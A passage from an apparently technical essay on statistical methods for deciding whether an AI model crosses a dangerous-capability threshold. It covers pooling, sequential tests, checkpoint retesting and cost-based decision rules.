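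A developer should therefore fix its prior before it sees the results, base it on earlier task suites where it can, and report how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. If the model comes out below the danger threshold under only one of the priors, the evidence isn't strong enough to rule the capability out.

### Are the tasks exchangeable?

Partial pooling assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the evaluator has no reason to expect the model to do better on one task than on another. Expert-built tasks often violate this assumption, because their designers may have deliberately made some harder or may know that several need the same trick.

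Evaluators usually respond by putting the known differences into the statistical model. Luettgau and colleagues did this with GAIA's three difficulty levels, so they only had to assume that tasks of the same difficulty were exchangeable. An evaluator can also add a level for task families, and use software to look for families that aren't obvious. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of text) and report errors 4% to 73% lower on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts.

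This works only if the evaluator knows which differences affect an AI model's performance. NIST found that the difficulty labels question writers gave to a graduate-level science benchmark were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. Two tasks that look alike to an expert may be very different for an AI, and vice versa.

The tasks an attacker faces may not be exchangeable with the tested ones, which is a worse problem. Milletarì and Kundu warn that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different sampling model, and that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues that adding tasks won't always fix an agent leaderboard either.

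### When the hardest step matters most

Partial pooling is good at estimating averages, but some dangers depend on a model completing every step of a task. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the model succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 5% of the time. The average is 62%, but if the steps are independent, the model has only a 4% chance of completing all three in one attempt.

The laboratory trial of AI help for novices, described in the first section, shows this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave participants five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Few people finished the harder tasks, so the researchers fitted a partial-pooling model to all five after the fact. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical unseen task of this kind by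 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Only four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). But those with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The exception was finishing the molecular cloning task, where the AI models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. With so few completions, the trial can't rule out a benefit from AI. However, a pooled average could easily have hidden a bottleneck at molecular cloning.

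The estimate of 1.42 also depends on the assumption that the tasks are exchangeable. One of the five tasks was basic pipetting and another was a measurement made after the virus work, and the researchers left both out of the core sequence. It isn't clear that results on either help much in predicting results on an unseen step in building a virus. Hong and colleagues checked other statistical models, with and without pooling across tasks. The pooled estimates were similar, but the estimates for individual tasks differed, and those matter most when one step is the bottleneck.

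A hierarchical model can be used to estimate the chance of completing a chain of tasks, including retries, if the analyst uses the full range of plausible success rates for each task and not only the average. For an example task with no successes in eight attempts, the average estimate is 1.3%. A fixed rate of 1.3% would give a 73% chance of at least one success in a hundred tries. But the beta-binomial model assigns a high probability to a true rate near zero, which lowers that chance to about 26%. This is still too high to treat the step as impossible for an attacker who can make a hundred tries and recognise a success.

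### Borrowing from older models

An evaluator can also pool across AI models. Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing the results of each evaluation as a prior for the next, or using one model's results to predict those of another from the same developer. The gain could be large when there are few tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted the ability of new coding agents from other agents' results. Before a new agent had attempted any task, the prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks, so a prior like that would be as informative as the whole suite in the ten-task example. The prediction's advantage disappeared by about 40 tasks.

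But the agents in that test were new combinations of language models and agent software. Predicting how a model from a new generation will perform is probably harder, and a developer most needs the danger-threshold test when a new model may be much better than its predecessors.

Suppose the developer expects an average success rate of 5% based on older models, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The new model scores 15% with a standard error of 9 points. Treating both as normal distributions gives the new score a weight of one tenth, so the combined estimate is 6%. Even if the new model had scored 35%, above the threshold, the combined estimate would be 8%, and the developer would have cleared the model almost entirely because of how older models scored.

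A prior with long tails helps because new results can override it when they conflict strongly with it. Modelling a trend across generations also helps if progress is smooth. It is safer to borrow only what is likely to carry over, such as the relative difficulty of tasks, and to estimate the new model's overall ability without pooling. The slope describing how quickly success falls as tasks get longer may carry over completely, since METR has found that using one slope for all models predicts results best. Sharing the slope doesn't pull the estimate of a new model's ability towards the old level.

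A developer can also run the analysis with and without the older models. If it can rule out the capability only by including them, it is assuming that the new model isn't much more capable than they are, which is what the test was supposed to check.

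## Sequential testing

A developer with inconclusive results will often want to gather more data and repeat the analysis. A sequential test allows this because it sets the stopping rule in advance. Without such a rule, each repeat gives a dangerous model another chance to pass.

Suppose a developer tries new tasks one at a time, with one attempt each, and recalculates the exact 95% upper bound after every attempt. It clears the model as soon as the bound falls below the 30% threshold. This happens after 9 attempts with no successes, 14 with one, 19 with two, 24 with three or 28 with four. A model with a true success rate of exactly 30% has a 4% chance of passing at the 9th attempt, and if it doesn't, it can still pass at the 14th or later. By the 28th attempt, the chance that it has passed is almost 11%, more than twice the 5% the developer meant to allow.

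Medical statisticians worked out how quickly this error grows in drug trials. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, repeating a 5% test on accumulating data raises the overall error to 8% with two looks at the data, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 53% with a thousand and 100% with unlimited looks.

### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses after every observation. Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time if it has the dangerous capability and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The developer keeps track of one number:

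Λ = (chance of the results so far if the capability is present) / (chance of the same results if it is absent)

Λ starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The test ends with "present" if Λ rises to an upper limit A and with "absent" if it falls to a lower limit B.

The limits follow from the error rates the developer will accept. Let α be the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of a missed capability. Any run of results that ends the test with "present" is at least A times as likely if the capability is present as if it is absent, so the same is true of the total probability of ending with "present". That probability is 1 − β if the capability is present and α if it is absent, so the upper limit A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same argument for "absent" shows that the lower limit B must be at least β/(1 − α).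 Wald's test uses these two values as its limits, which are 19 and 1/19 when both error rates are 5%.

Ten straight failures lower the likelihood ratio Λ to about 0.047, just below the threshold of 1/19, so the test ends with the verdict "absent". Two successes at the start raise Λ to 36, and the test ends with "present". A single success multiplies Λ by 6, and about six failures cancel it out.

| Successes so far | Attempts needed to clear the model, one planned check | Attempts needed to clear it, Wald's test | Wald's test ends with "present" if this happens within |
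|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 14 | 17 | – |
| 2 | 19 | 24 | 4 attempts |
| 3 | 24 | 31 | 10 attempts |

Being able to check after every result requires the extra attempts in the third column. The chance of missing a capability that succeeds 30% of the time is about 4.5%, however long the test runs. The false-alarm rate at a 5% success rate is about 3%.

A fixed test with nearly the same error rates needs 24 attempts, with four or more successes indicating that the capability is present. Wald's test takes about 14 attempts on average, or 40% fewer, if the model's true success rate is 5%, and about 10 if it is 30%. However, about 7% of Wald tests at the 5% rate would run past 24 attempts.

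Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also built a version of Wald's test for dangerous capabilities. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials than a fixed test with the same guarantees. That figure is an average for cases where the capability is absent, and it assumes independent trials. The test saves fewer trials when a model is near the threshold. If a model's true rate is 15%, the score in the ten-task example, Λ has almost no tendency to rise or fall. The test would then take about 20 attempts on average and end with "absent" only about half the time.

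Industry uses sequential tests for similar reasons. In its standard on sequential sampling for product inspection, ISO (2006) states that sequential plans have the smallest average sample size of any plans with similar statistical properties. It adds that when ordinary plans need prohibitively large samples, inspectors accept more wrong decisions or even give up on acceptance sampling. Developers with few expert-built tasks may be tempted to do the same.

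Independence between observations matters even more in a sequential test than in a fixed one. If the developer in the ten-task example had applied Wald's test to individual attempts, working through the tasks in order, the test would have ended with "absent" after eight failures on task 1 and two on task 2, before the model had tried the other eight tasks. To use the test safely, the developer has to count one attempt per task or treat each task's average score as a single observation.

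### Scheduled looks

Checking after every result is often impractical, because experts build and run tasks in batches. Group-sequential designs, which are common in drug trials, schedule a few looks at the data in advance and make each one stricter than a single test would be. Pocock's design uses the same strict standard at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end. An error-spending design specifies how much of the 5% error rate researchers may have used by the time they have collected a given share of the data, so the looks don't have to be evenly spaced.

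The developer could plan to check the results after 10 tasks and again after 21, with one attempt per task. At the first check, it clears the model only if every attempt has failed. A model with a 30% success rate has a 2.8% chance of passing this check. At the second, the developer clears the model if it has succeeded at most twice in all 21 attempts, which raises that model's total chance of passing by 1.8 percentage points, to just under 5%. A fixed test that allows two successes needs 19 tasks, so the early check adds two tasks in the worst case. But a model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of passing at the first check, so testing it takes about 14 tasks on average. Its overall chance of passing is 92%, compared with 93% in the fixed test.

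*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's design to 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 percentage points saved 80% of the cost. The method assumes that observations are independent and that the test statistic roughly follows a bell curve. Testing started with 600 examples and added 100 at a time, so these assumptions were far safer than they would be with ten tasks. The plan for 10 and 21 tasks uses exact binomial probabilities to avoid the second assumption.

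### Looking at any time

Anytime-valid methods don't require a schedule. They work like a betting game in which the developer starts with one unit of money and bets, before each task, that the model will score below 30%. If the model's average score on the task is x, the developer's money is multiplied by 1 + 1.19 × (0.30 − x). A complete failure multiplies it by 1.36, and a complete success divides it by 6. (The 1.19 makes this equivalent to Wald's ratio turned upside down. Other stakes are also valid if the developer chooses them before seeing the result.)

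If the model's true success rate is 30% or more, these bets can't make money on average. The amount of money at any point is called an e-value, and its record over time is an e-process. The main result, explained in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), is that if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A developer that clears the model only after its money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of missing the capability, even if it checks constantly, pauses for lack of funds or later decides to continue.

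In the ten-task example, the developer ends with 2.6 units. Its money would not have reached 20 at any point, whatever the order of the tasks, so the developer could not have cleared the model by stopping early.

The same method gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance. To find the upper end of the sequence in the example, the developer repeats the bets against each possible success rate and keeps the rates for which its money stays below 20. The upper end is about 49%, compared with 31% from the t distribution. It is higher partly because the method lets the developer check the results any number of times, and partly because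 it doesn't assume a bell curve.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees (2026)*, a review of statistical practice, also found in simulations that its e-processes detected a real effect less often, at any given sample size, than a fixed test planned for that size. A developer that can commit to two or three looks at the data should probably do so, because that gives more power than an e-process.

Hsu and Shekhar also use older models' results to choose which questions to ask next. This is safer than putting those results into a prior, because wrong predictions make the interval shrink more slowly but don't invalidate it. But their guarantee covers the average score on a fixed set of questions, not on the wider set that a danger threshold is about. They found that choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than their elaborate rules.

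Testing can stop at any time, but not every task can be used. The bets are fair only if a model over the threshold would have at least a 30% chance of succeeding at each new task, given all the earlier results. A near-copy of a task the model has already failed doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a task the developer picks because it expects the model to fail.

Evaluators may have good reasons to choose tasks based on earlier results. After seeing the result of task 10, for example, they might want to build several more like it. Zhou and colleagues note that freely chosen samples can't test average performance, so they test whether there is any sizeable group of cases on which the system performs below a set standard. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But if a system passes such an audit, this shows only that the auditor's strategy didn't find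 a weak group. Concluding that no such group exists requires assuming that the auditor would eventually have found it.

### Bayesian stopping and optstop

After each result, a Bayesian analyst can calculate the probability that the model is over the threshold and stop testing when that probability is low enough. Pilditch cites the principle that the posterior depends only on the data and the prior, so the reason for stopping doesn't change it. If the prior is right, no more than 5% of the models cleared at a probability of 5% or less will be over the threshold.

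Clearing a model when its probability of being over the threshold is low doesn't limit the error rate for a model right at the threshold. Suppose the developer starts with a flat prior and clears a model once the probability that its success rate exceeds 30% falls below 5%. Eight straight failures would clear the model. A model with a true rate of exactly 30% would be cleared about 14% of the time within 27 attempts. This figure can be higher than 5% because, under a flat prior, most models above 30% are far above it and easy to catch. A developer that expects models to be just over the threshold needs a prior that reflects this, or a limit on the error rate at the threshold.

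Pilditch's optstop, software that the UK AI Security Institute released in August 2026, uses Bayesian stopping to save compute. It stops testing when an estimate is precise, whether or not the model is near a threshold. By default it calculates 97% credible intervals, and in the main tests it stopped once the interval was less than 5 percentage points wide. As a fallback, it also stops when more data no longer narrows the interval much. It applies the rule separately to each item and to each combination of model and benchmark.

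Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because a run of failures can produce a narrow interval around a rate that is too low. So when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.

Pilditch tested the optstop software in nine settings, one for each combination of three score types and three performance levels. Each setting had about 200 items and ten attempts per item. Pilditch ran all the planned attempts and recorded when optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts, and its early scores differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. Three settings had too little data to show on their own that the early and full scores were equivalent, but a pooled analysis of all nine found no meaningful difference.

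None of the nine settings tested the extra caution, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with an actual success rate of 0.65%. Without the caution, the software stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%. With it, the software continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. But this simulation turned the caution on when the estimated success rate was below 10%, instead of the default 1%. With the default setting, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it.

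These results support using optstop on large benchmarks but don't validate it for ten expert-built tasks. Pilditch notes that smaller designs offer smaller potential savings. In separate simulations with 20 to 100 items, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, making them too unreliable to rule out a dangerous capability.

The more basic problem is that optstop estimates the average over the tasks tested. With about 48 attempts on each of the ten example tasks, the interval for that average would be about 5 points wide, and optstop could stop testing. But the standard error for the average over the wider set of tasks would still be more than 8 points.

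### Whether to build another task

At Jaffe and Sherburn's prices, halving the 80 attempts in the example would save about $11,000, little more than the cost of a single human baseline run on a new task. When tasks are scarce, the developer will usually do better to run all the planned attempts and use sequential testing only to decide whether to build more tasks.

In the betting calculation, the developer has 2.6 units after ten tasks and needs 20 to clear the model. Getting there would take at least seven more tasks, and seven would be enough only if the model failed every attempt on all of them. If the beta-binomial estimates from the partial-pooling analysis are right, the chance of that is about 8%. Unless the developer is prepared to build many more than seven tasks, it should probably add the safeguards now. The choice also depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

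Building tasks in stages can also take longer, which matters when a release date is close. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on cheaper evaluation and warns that sequential methods can increase the total time even when they reduce the number of tests. It also reports that the savings depend on difficulty, and that comparing two closely matched models may take almost the full benchmark. A developer short of time could have experts build the second batch while the first is running, but it might then pay for tasks it doesn't need.

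### Testing successive versions

Developers test a series of models, including checkpoints (versions saved during training) and later releases. If a model does not pass at one checkpoint and the developer tests the next one, the model gets another chance to pass by luck, as it would with repeated looks at one model.

The developer can't simply combine results from different versions of the model, because the success rate may have changed between versions. Each version has to pass on its own results, just as it does when the developer borrows results from older models.

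Suppose the developer will test three checkpoints: one halfway through training, one at the end and one just before release. It uses the 30% threshold, tries each task once and clears a checkpoint only if every attempt fails. It wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of the three. The table compares three plans, all of which use new tasks at each checkpoint.

| Plan | Straight failures needed per checkpoint | Highest chance of wrongly clearing at least one | Chance that a 5% model passes at the last checkpoint |
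|---|---|---|---|
| Test each checkpoint at 5% | 9 | 12% | 63% |
| Divide the 5% equally among them | 12 | 4% | 54% |
| Test each at 5%, but keep safeguards permanently once one fails to pass | 9 | 4% | 25% |

The first plan makes no correction, and its error rate is too high. The second uses Bonferroni's correction, which requires three more tasks per checkpoint. The third keeps the safeguards permanently once any checkpoint fails. It needs no correction because a wrong clearance can happen only if the first checkpoint over the threshold passes. But a false alarm is also permanent, so a safe model has to pass all three tests to be cleared. The second plan is better for a developer that wants to be able to remove safeguards later, and the third for one willing to keep them.

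The second plan takes 36 tasks if the developer builds new ones for every checkpoint, but only 12 if the developer reuses them. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner (2026)* explains that the correction doesn't depend on how the tests are related. Each test still has to be valid on its own, which it won't be if the developer has trained the model on the tasks or used the scores to choose which checkpoint to release.

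Reused tasks may also miss new kinds of ability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities (2024)* models what happens if evaluators stop building tests for more advanced dangers and their detection rate drops to 10%. The chance of never detecting that a danger threshold had been crossed was about 40% in one scenario and about 10% in another, which had a different detection rate before the drop. A developer should therefore keep some of its task-building budget for later checkpoints, when the model is most likely to have gained an ability that the first tasks didn't cover.

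The developer may not know the number of versions in advance, especially if a framework requires regular retesting. It can then use half the remaining error budget each time, so the first version gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. With the 30% threshold, this takes 11 straight failures for the first version, 13 for the second and 15 for the third, or about two more tasks for each new version.

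## Choosing when the two errors cost different amounts

The calculations so far have mostly used a 5% standard without justification. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) objects to the same convention in medicine, where researchers usually fix one error rate at 5% and the other at 10% to 20%. The theory of hypothesis testing doesn't justify these numbers or account for how much harm each error does. A developer that can put a number on the harm from each error can work out its own standard.

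### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, given the test results. If the developer adds safeguards, they are a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it leaves them out, the expected cost is p × C(missed capability). Adding safeguards is cheaper when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(missed capability)]

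The cut-off depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If missing a capability is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%.

In the ten-task example, counting tasks put p at about 6% (with a roughly flat prior). Adding safeguards then has an expected cost of 0.94, and leaving them out has an expected cost of 0.06 × 19 = 1.14, so the developer should add them. Counting attempts, which wrongly treats all 80 as independent, put p at about 0.01%. The expected cost of leaving safeguards out would then seem to be only 0.002, and the developer would decide not to add them.

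A developer can use this rule without knowing the exact cost ratio. It only needs to judge whether the ratio is above or below (1 − p)/p, the point at which its decision would change.

| Analysis of the ten tasks | Chance the model is over the threshold | Add safeguards if a missed capability is worse than a false alarm by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| Counting attempts | 0.01% | 10,000 |
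| Counting tasks, t distribution | 6% | 16 |
| Partial pooling, prior from HiBayES | 7% | 13 |
| Partial pooling, all values of ρ equally likely | 12% | 7 |
| Partial pooling, ρ fixed at 0.57 | 15% | 6 |

Someone who thinks a missed capability is 100 times as bad as a false alarm would add the safeguards under every analysis except the first, while someone who thinks it is three times as bad would leave them out under all five. The choice among the last four analyses matters only if the ratio is between about 6 and 16.

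Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, derives a general form of the rule from signal detection theory, the theory of setting cut-offs on noisy measurements. In this version, the cost of an error is how much worse the wrong decision turns out than the right one would have in the same circumstances. For example, if safeguards would stop only half of the harm, the cost of leaving them out is half of the total harm.

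The costs also depend on the safeguard. Suppose a filter on dangerous questions and a halt to the release would each prevent harm worth 19. If an unnecessary filter costs 0.1 and an unnecessary halt costs 10, the cut-off is 0.5% for the filter and 34% for the halt. At a probability of 6%, the developer should add the filter but not halt the release. A framework that attaches one response to a threshold does not allow a different cut-off for each safeguard.

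### What each error costs in practice

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes both errors from the viewpoint of people who build cybersecurity tests. A test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious risks. A test that is too strict can cause unnecessary limits on developing or deploying a model, reduce the model's benefits, and make people trust the test less when a real risk appears.

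The lost benefits can include safety benefits. A model that finds security flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them, and a developer that withholds a biology model also withholds it from vaccine researchers. Safeguards can cause new harms too. Kaivanto's example is the replacement of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. These losses and harms belong in the calculation, and they raise the probability of danger at which safeguards are worth adding.

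Loss of credibility is harder to quantify. With a 5% cut-off, 19 out of 20 models that only just trigger safeguards will be below the danger threshold. That is the right policy if a missed capability is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but staff who see repeated false alarms may stop taking them seriously. The estimated harm of a false alarm should include the chance that it makes people ignore a later warning.

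The two errors also harm different people. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide for deciding whether products meet a specification, calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. A developer loses revenue from a false alarm, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed capability. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will probably set the cost ratio too low.

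There is no standard figure to use instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that setting limits on risk directly requires difficult discussions about values that include people from outside the companies. Kaivanto goes further, arguing that nobody can credibly identify the error costs of general-purpose models because they have so many uses. This is a good reason to distrust a precise cost ratio, but it matters less when every plausible ratio is on the same side of the break-even point.

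### When another task is worth building

More testing is worth paying for only if the result could change what the developer does. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to a company's evaluation programme, arguing that the programme has value only if its findings change what the company repairs. The programme produced findings every fortnight, but only three changes reached production in five months. The paper acknowledges that the company may have bundled its changes together.

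The expected cost of the best decision available now sets an upper limit on the value of more information. In the example, that decision is to add safeguards, at an expected cost of 0.94, where 1 is the cost of a false alarm. Perfect information would prevent both errors and reduce the expected cost to zero, so no amount of testing is worth more than 0.94.

A single new task is worth less than this. Suppose the developer builds an eleventh task and runs the model on it eight times. The chance that the model is over the threshold falls from 6% to about 3.6% if it fails every time, and to about 4.4% if it succeeds once. The developer would leave out the safeguards after either result, but keep them after two or more successes. The beta-binomial estimates from the partial-pooling analysis give a 69% chance of no successes and an 8% chance of one. Releasing without safeguards would save 0.27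 cost units after no successes and 0.12 after one, so the new task is worth about 0.2 units on average.

At Jaffe and Sherburn's prices, two human runs and eight model runs on a task cost about $20,500. The eleventh task is worth building if a false alarm would cost more than about $100,000, not counting design work and delay. If the model instead made unlimited attempts at the existing tasks and still averaged 15%, the chance that it is over the threshold would be slightly above 5%, so the decision would not change.

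These figures depend on the developer starting so close to the cut-off. If the developer had started at 12%, complete failure on the new task would have lowered the chance only to about 7%. One more task could not then have changed the decision, so it would have been worth building only as part of a larger batch. The betting method needed at least seven more tasks because it also limits the error rate, which the expected-cost rule doesn't.

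The loss from delay depends on what the developer does with the model in the meantime. If the developer keeps safeguards on while experts build the task, it already incurs part of the loss from a possible false alarm, and the new task can prevent only the rest. If it releases the model without safeguards, it may be unable to reverse the decision, especially if it publishes the weights. Kaivanto, following economists' work in the 1970s on developing wilderness, counts the lost opportunity to learn more before an irreversible step as part of the loss from a missed capability. This favours adding removable safeguards first and testing afterwards.

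Planning around expected losses can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) reports that clinical trials designed to keep the expected loss from wrong choices below a medically meaningful amount need far fewer patients than trials designed to reach conventional power. The reduction may be smaller for AI developers, because the acceptable loss can be tiny compared with the harm from a missed capability.

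### When people cannot agree on the costs

A common alternative is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) explains. One considers only decision rules that keep the rate of the more serious error below a chosen limit, then picks the rule with the fewest errors of the other kind. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the example of cancer diagnosis, where telling a sick patient that they are healthy is much worse than the opposite mistake. An AI developer would limit how often a dangerous capability is missed.

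Minimax regret is useful when people can't agree on the probabilities. Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision would have been in the same circumstances. Manski recommends choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. When there are test data, he first averages regret over the samples that could have been drawn. This method requires no prior, but it still requires a judgment of how bad each error is.

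The table compares these approaches for ten independent tasks, each tried once. It assumes the model's true success rate is either 30% (dangerous) or 5% (safe), and that the errors cost 19 and 1. The expected-cost column also assumes that the two rates were equally likely before the test.

| The developer clears the model if it has | Chance of missing the capability | Chance of a false alarm | Expected cost | Largest regret |
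|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any result (no safeguards) | 100% | 0% | 9.5 | 19 |
| At most two successes | 38% | 1% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| At most one success | 15% | 9% | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| No successes | 2.8% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| No result (always add safeguards) | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

Assuming a 5% cap on missed capabilities, all three approaches give the same rule, which is to clear the model only if it has no successes. This rule has the lowest expected cost for any cost ratio between about 2.6 and 21. Because so few tasks allow only a few possible rules, people who disagree about costs may still agree on what to do.

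At a cost ratio of 30, the rules would no longer agree: the expected-cost rule would require safeguards whatever the result, while minimax regret and the 5% cap would still allow the developer to clear a model that had no successes. The cap doesn't depend on the cost ratio. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) defends caps on the grounds that costs can be harder to choose and interpret than a limit on an error rate. That is true, but choosing 5% instead of 1% is still a judgement about how bad the errors are, and that judgement is easier to scrutinise if the developer states the costs.

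Minimax regret is also a weak guide to how many tasks to build. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) shows that it gives no useful guidance on sample size without strong limits on how large the effects could be, and that the recommended size can change a lot with those limits. Setting them for a dangerous capability reopens the argument about the worst case.

Manski also points out that a decision-maker doesn't always have to choose one option for everyone. Without test data, if wrongly giving access without safeguards is 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the minimax-regret choice is to give 5% of users that access, because this makes the largest regret the same whether the model is dangerous or safe. A split like this suits medical treatments, where a mistake affects only the patients who are treated. It suits AI less well, since one attacker among the 5% could do most of the harm.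 Giving access to vetted users is better because it also lowers the chance that an attacker is among them.

### Turning a cost ratio into a safety buffer

A safety buffer expresses the same judgement as a score. The developer uses the cost ratio to find the cut-off probability, finds how many standard errors correspond to it, and subtracts that distance from the threshold:

score that triggers safeguards = threshold − t × standard error

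In the example, the value of t for a 5% cut-off is 1.83 and the standard error is 8.9 points, so the buffer is about 16 points. Any score above 13.7% triggers safeguards, so the model's score of 15% triggers them. If the developer had used a normal distribution instead of the t distribution, the trigger would have been 15.4% and the model would not have reached it.

| Missed capability costs this many times as much | Trigger score with 10 tasks | Trigger score with 80 tasks |
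|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17.7% | 24.7% |
| 19 | 13.7% | 23.2% |
| 99 | 4.9% | 20.3% |
| 999 | None: always add safeguards | 16.9% |

The table uses the standard errors from the earlier comparison of test designs, with one attempt per task in the 80-task design. More tasks make the buffer smaller, so fewer safe models trigger safeguards. A fixed buffer is only approximate, because the standard error changes with the results, and the t distribution is less reliable at the very small probabilities in the last two rows.

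Engineers call this a guard band. OIML describes a common default of two standard uncertainties, which limits the chance of accepting a bad item to 2.3%. Under the expected-cost rule, that implies that accepting a bad item is about 43 times as costly as rejecting a good one. OIML also gives an example with the buffer on the other side of the limit, where a laboratory testing livestock for a banned steroid wants to be confident that the limit has been passed before it acts. The laboratory measures ten samples to find how much its results vary, multiplies the standard deviation by 1.83, and treats an animal as suspect only if its result exceeds the limit by that amount.

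These buffers cover only random error. OIML assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for known systematic errors. If a developer expects better prompts or tools to raise the score by five points, it should lower the trigger by a further five points. Some frontier safety frameworks include margins of this kind.

### If a missed capability could be catastrophic

One objection is that none of this matters if a missed capability could kill millions of people. Missing it would be so much worse than a false alarm that the cut-off would be close to zero, and the developer would have to add safeguards whatever the test results were.

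Kaivanto replies that decision theory works only if losses are finite. People who refuse to trade off a value against anything else are in effect treating its loss as infinite, and advocates of unrestricted innovation can do the same with the benefits they fear losing. The calculation then can't settle the dispute. But a finite loss can still be huge, so the reply answers only the most extreme form of the objection.

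A better reply is that a model can cross a threshold without causing a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as a million false alarms, and releasing an over-threshold model without safeguards raises its probability by one in 10,000. Missing the capability is then as bad, in expectation, as 100 false alarms, so the cut-off is about 1%. The one in 10,000 is very hard to estimate, which is why *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes limits on risk as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies define them anyway.

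The evidence needed also grows slowly with the cost ratio. If a model is again equally likely to have a success rate of 30% or 5%, ten straight failures on independent tasks are enough to clear it at a cost ratio of 19. A ratio of 1,000 requires 23 failures, and a ratio of a million requires 46.

That last calculation assumes that the test works. If there is a 2% chance that a dangerous model would fail every task because of poor prompting, no number of failures can lower the odds of danger by more than a factor of 50. Starting from even odds, a developer with a cost ratio above 50 could never clear the model on these tests alone. The objection is right about many borderline models. When the possible harm is extreme, a few expert-built tasks can't justify leaving out cheap safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to a model that it couldn't show was below a threshold. The calculation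 can still help a developer choose between safeguards with very different costs, and decide whether to spend more money on tasks or on better prompting.

### Late warnings and competition

The expected-cost rule applies to one decision, but developers have to keep detecting danger as models improve. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* describes this process mathematically. It places danger on a single scale and assumes that tests never give false positives. It estimates a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

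If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the chance that they have missed a threshold the model has passed by d units is e^(−kd). The average underestimate settles at about 1/k. For example, when a model is one unit over the threshold, tests with k = 2 have a 14% chance of having missed it, and tests with k = 0.5 have a 61% chance.

The paper compares two test suites, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Danger rises by one unit per period, and the threshold is halfway up a ten-unit scale. The better suite detects the crossing 0.5 periods late on average, and the weaker one 1.5 periods late. If detection becomes much worse soon after the threshold, the weaker suite's average lag falls to 1.27 periods, because the average leaves out missed crossings, which are now much more common. A developer that tracked only the lag could think its tests had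 improved. If the threshold lies beyond the point where detection gets worse, both suites miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

These numbers are illustrative. The paper says that the detection rates of real evaluations are difficult to work out and that its strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The model also has no false positives, so it can't show how much extra sensitivity is worth when that sensitivity brings more false positives.

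In the paper's simulation of competition, developers spend less on new tests as the rewards for releasing models grow. The early tests keep the underestimate small for a while, so people may think they understand the danger. Then models exceed what the tests can measure, and the underestimate grows rapidly around the threshold. The paper also warns, without simulating it, that developers facing a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and design new tests to justify the dismissal. Detecting the danger quickly would then be of little use.

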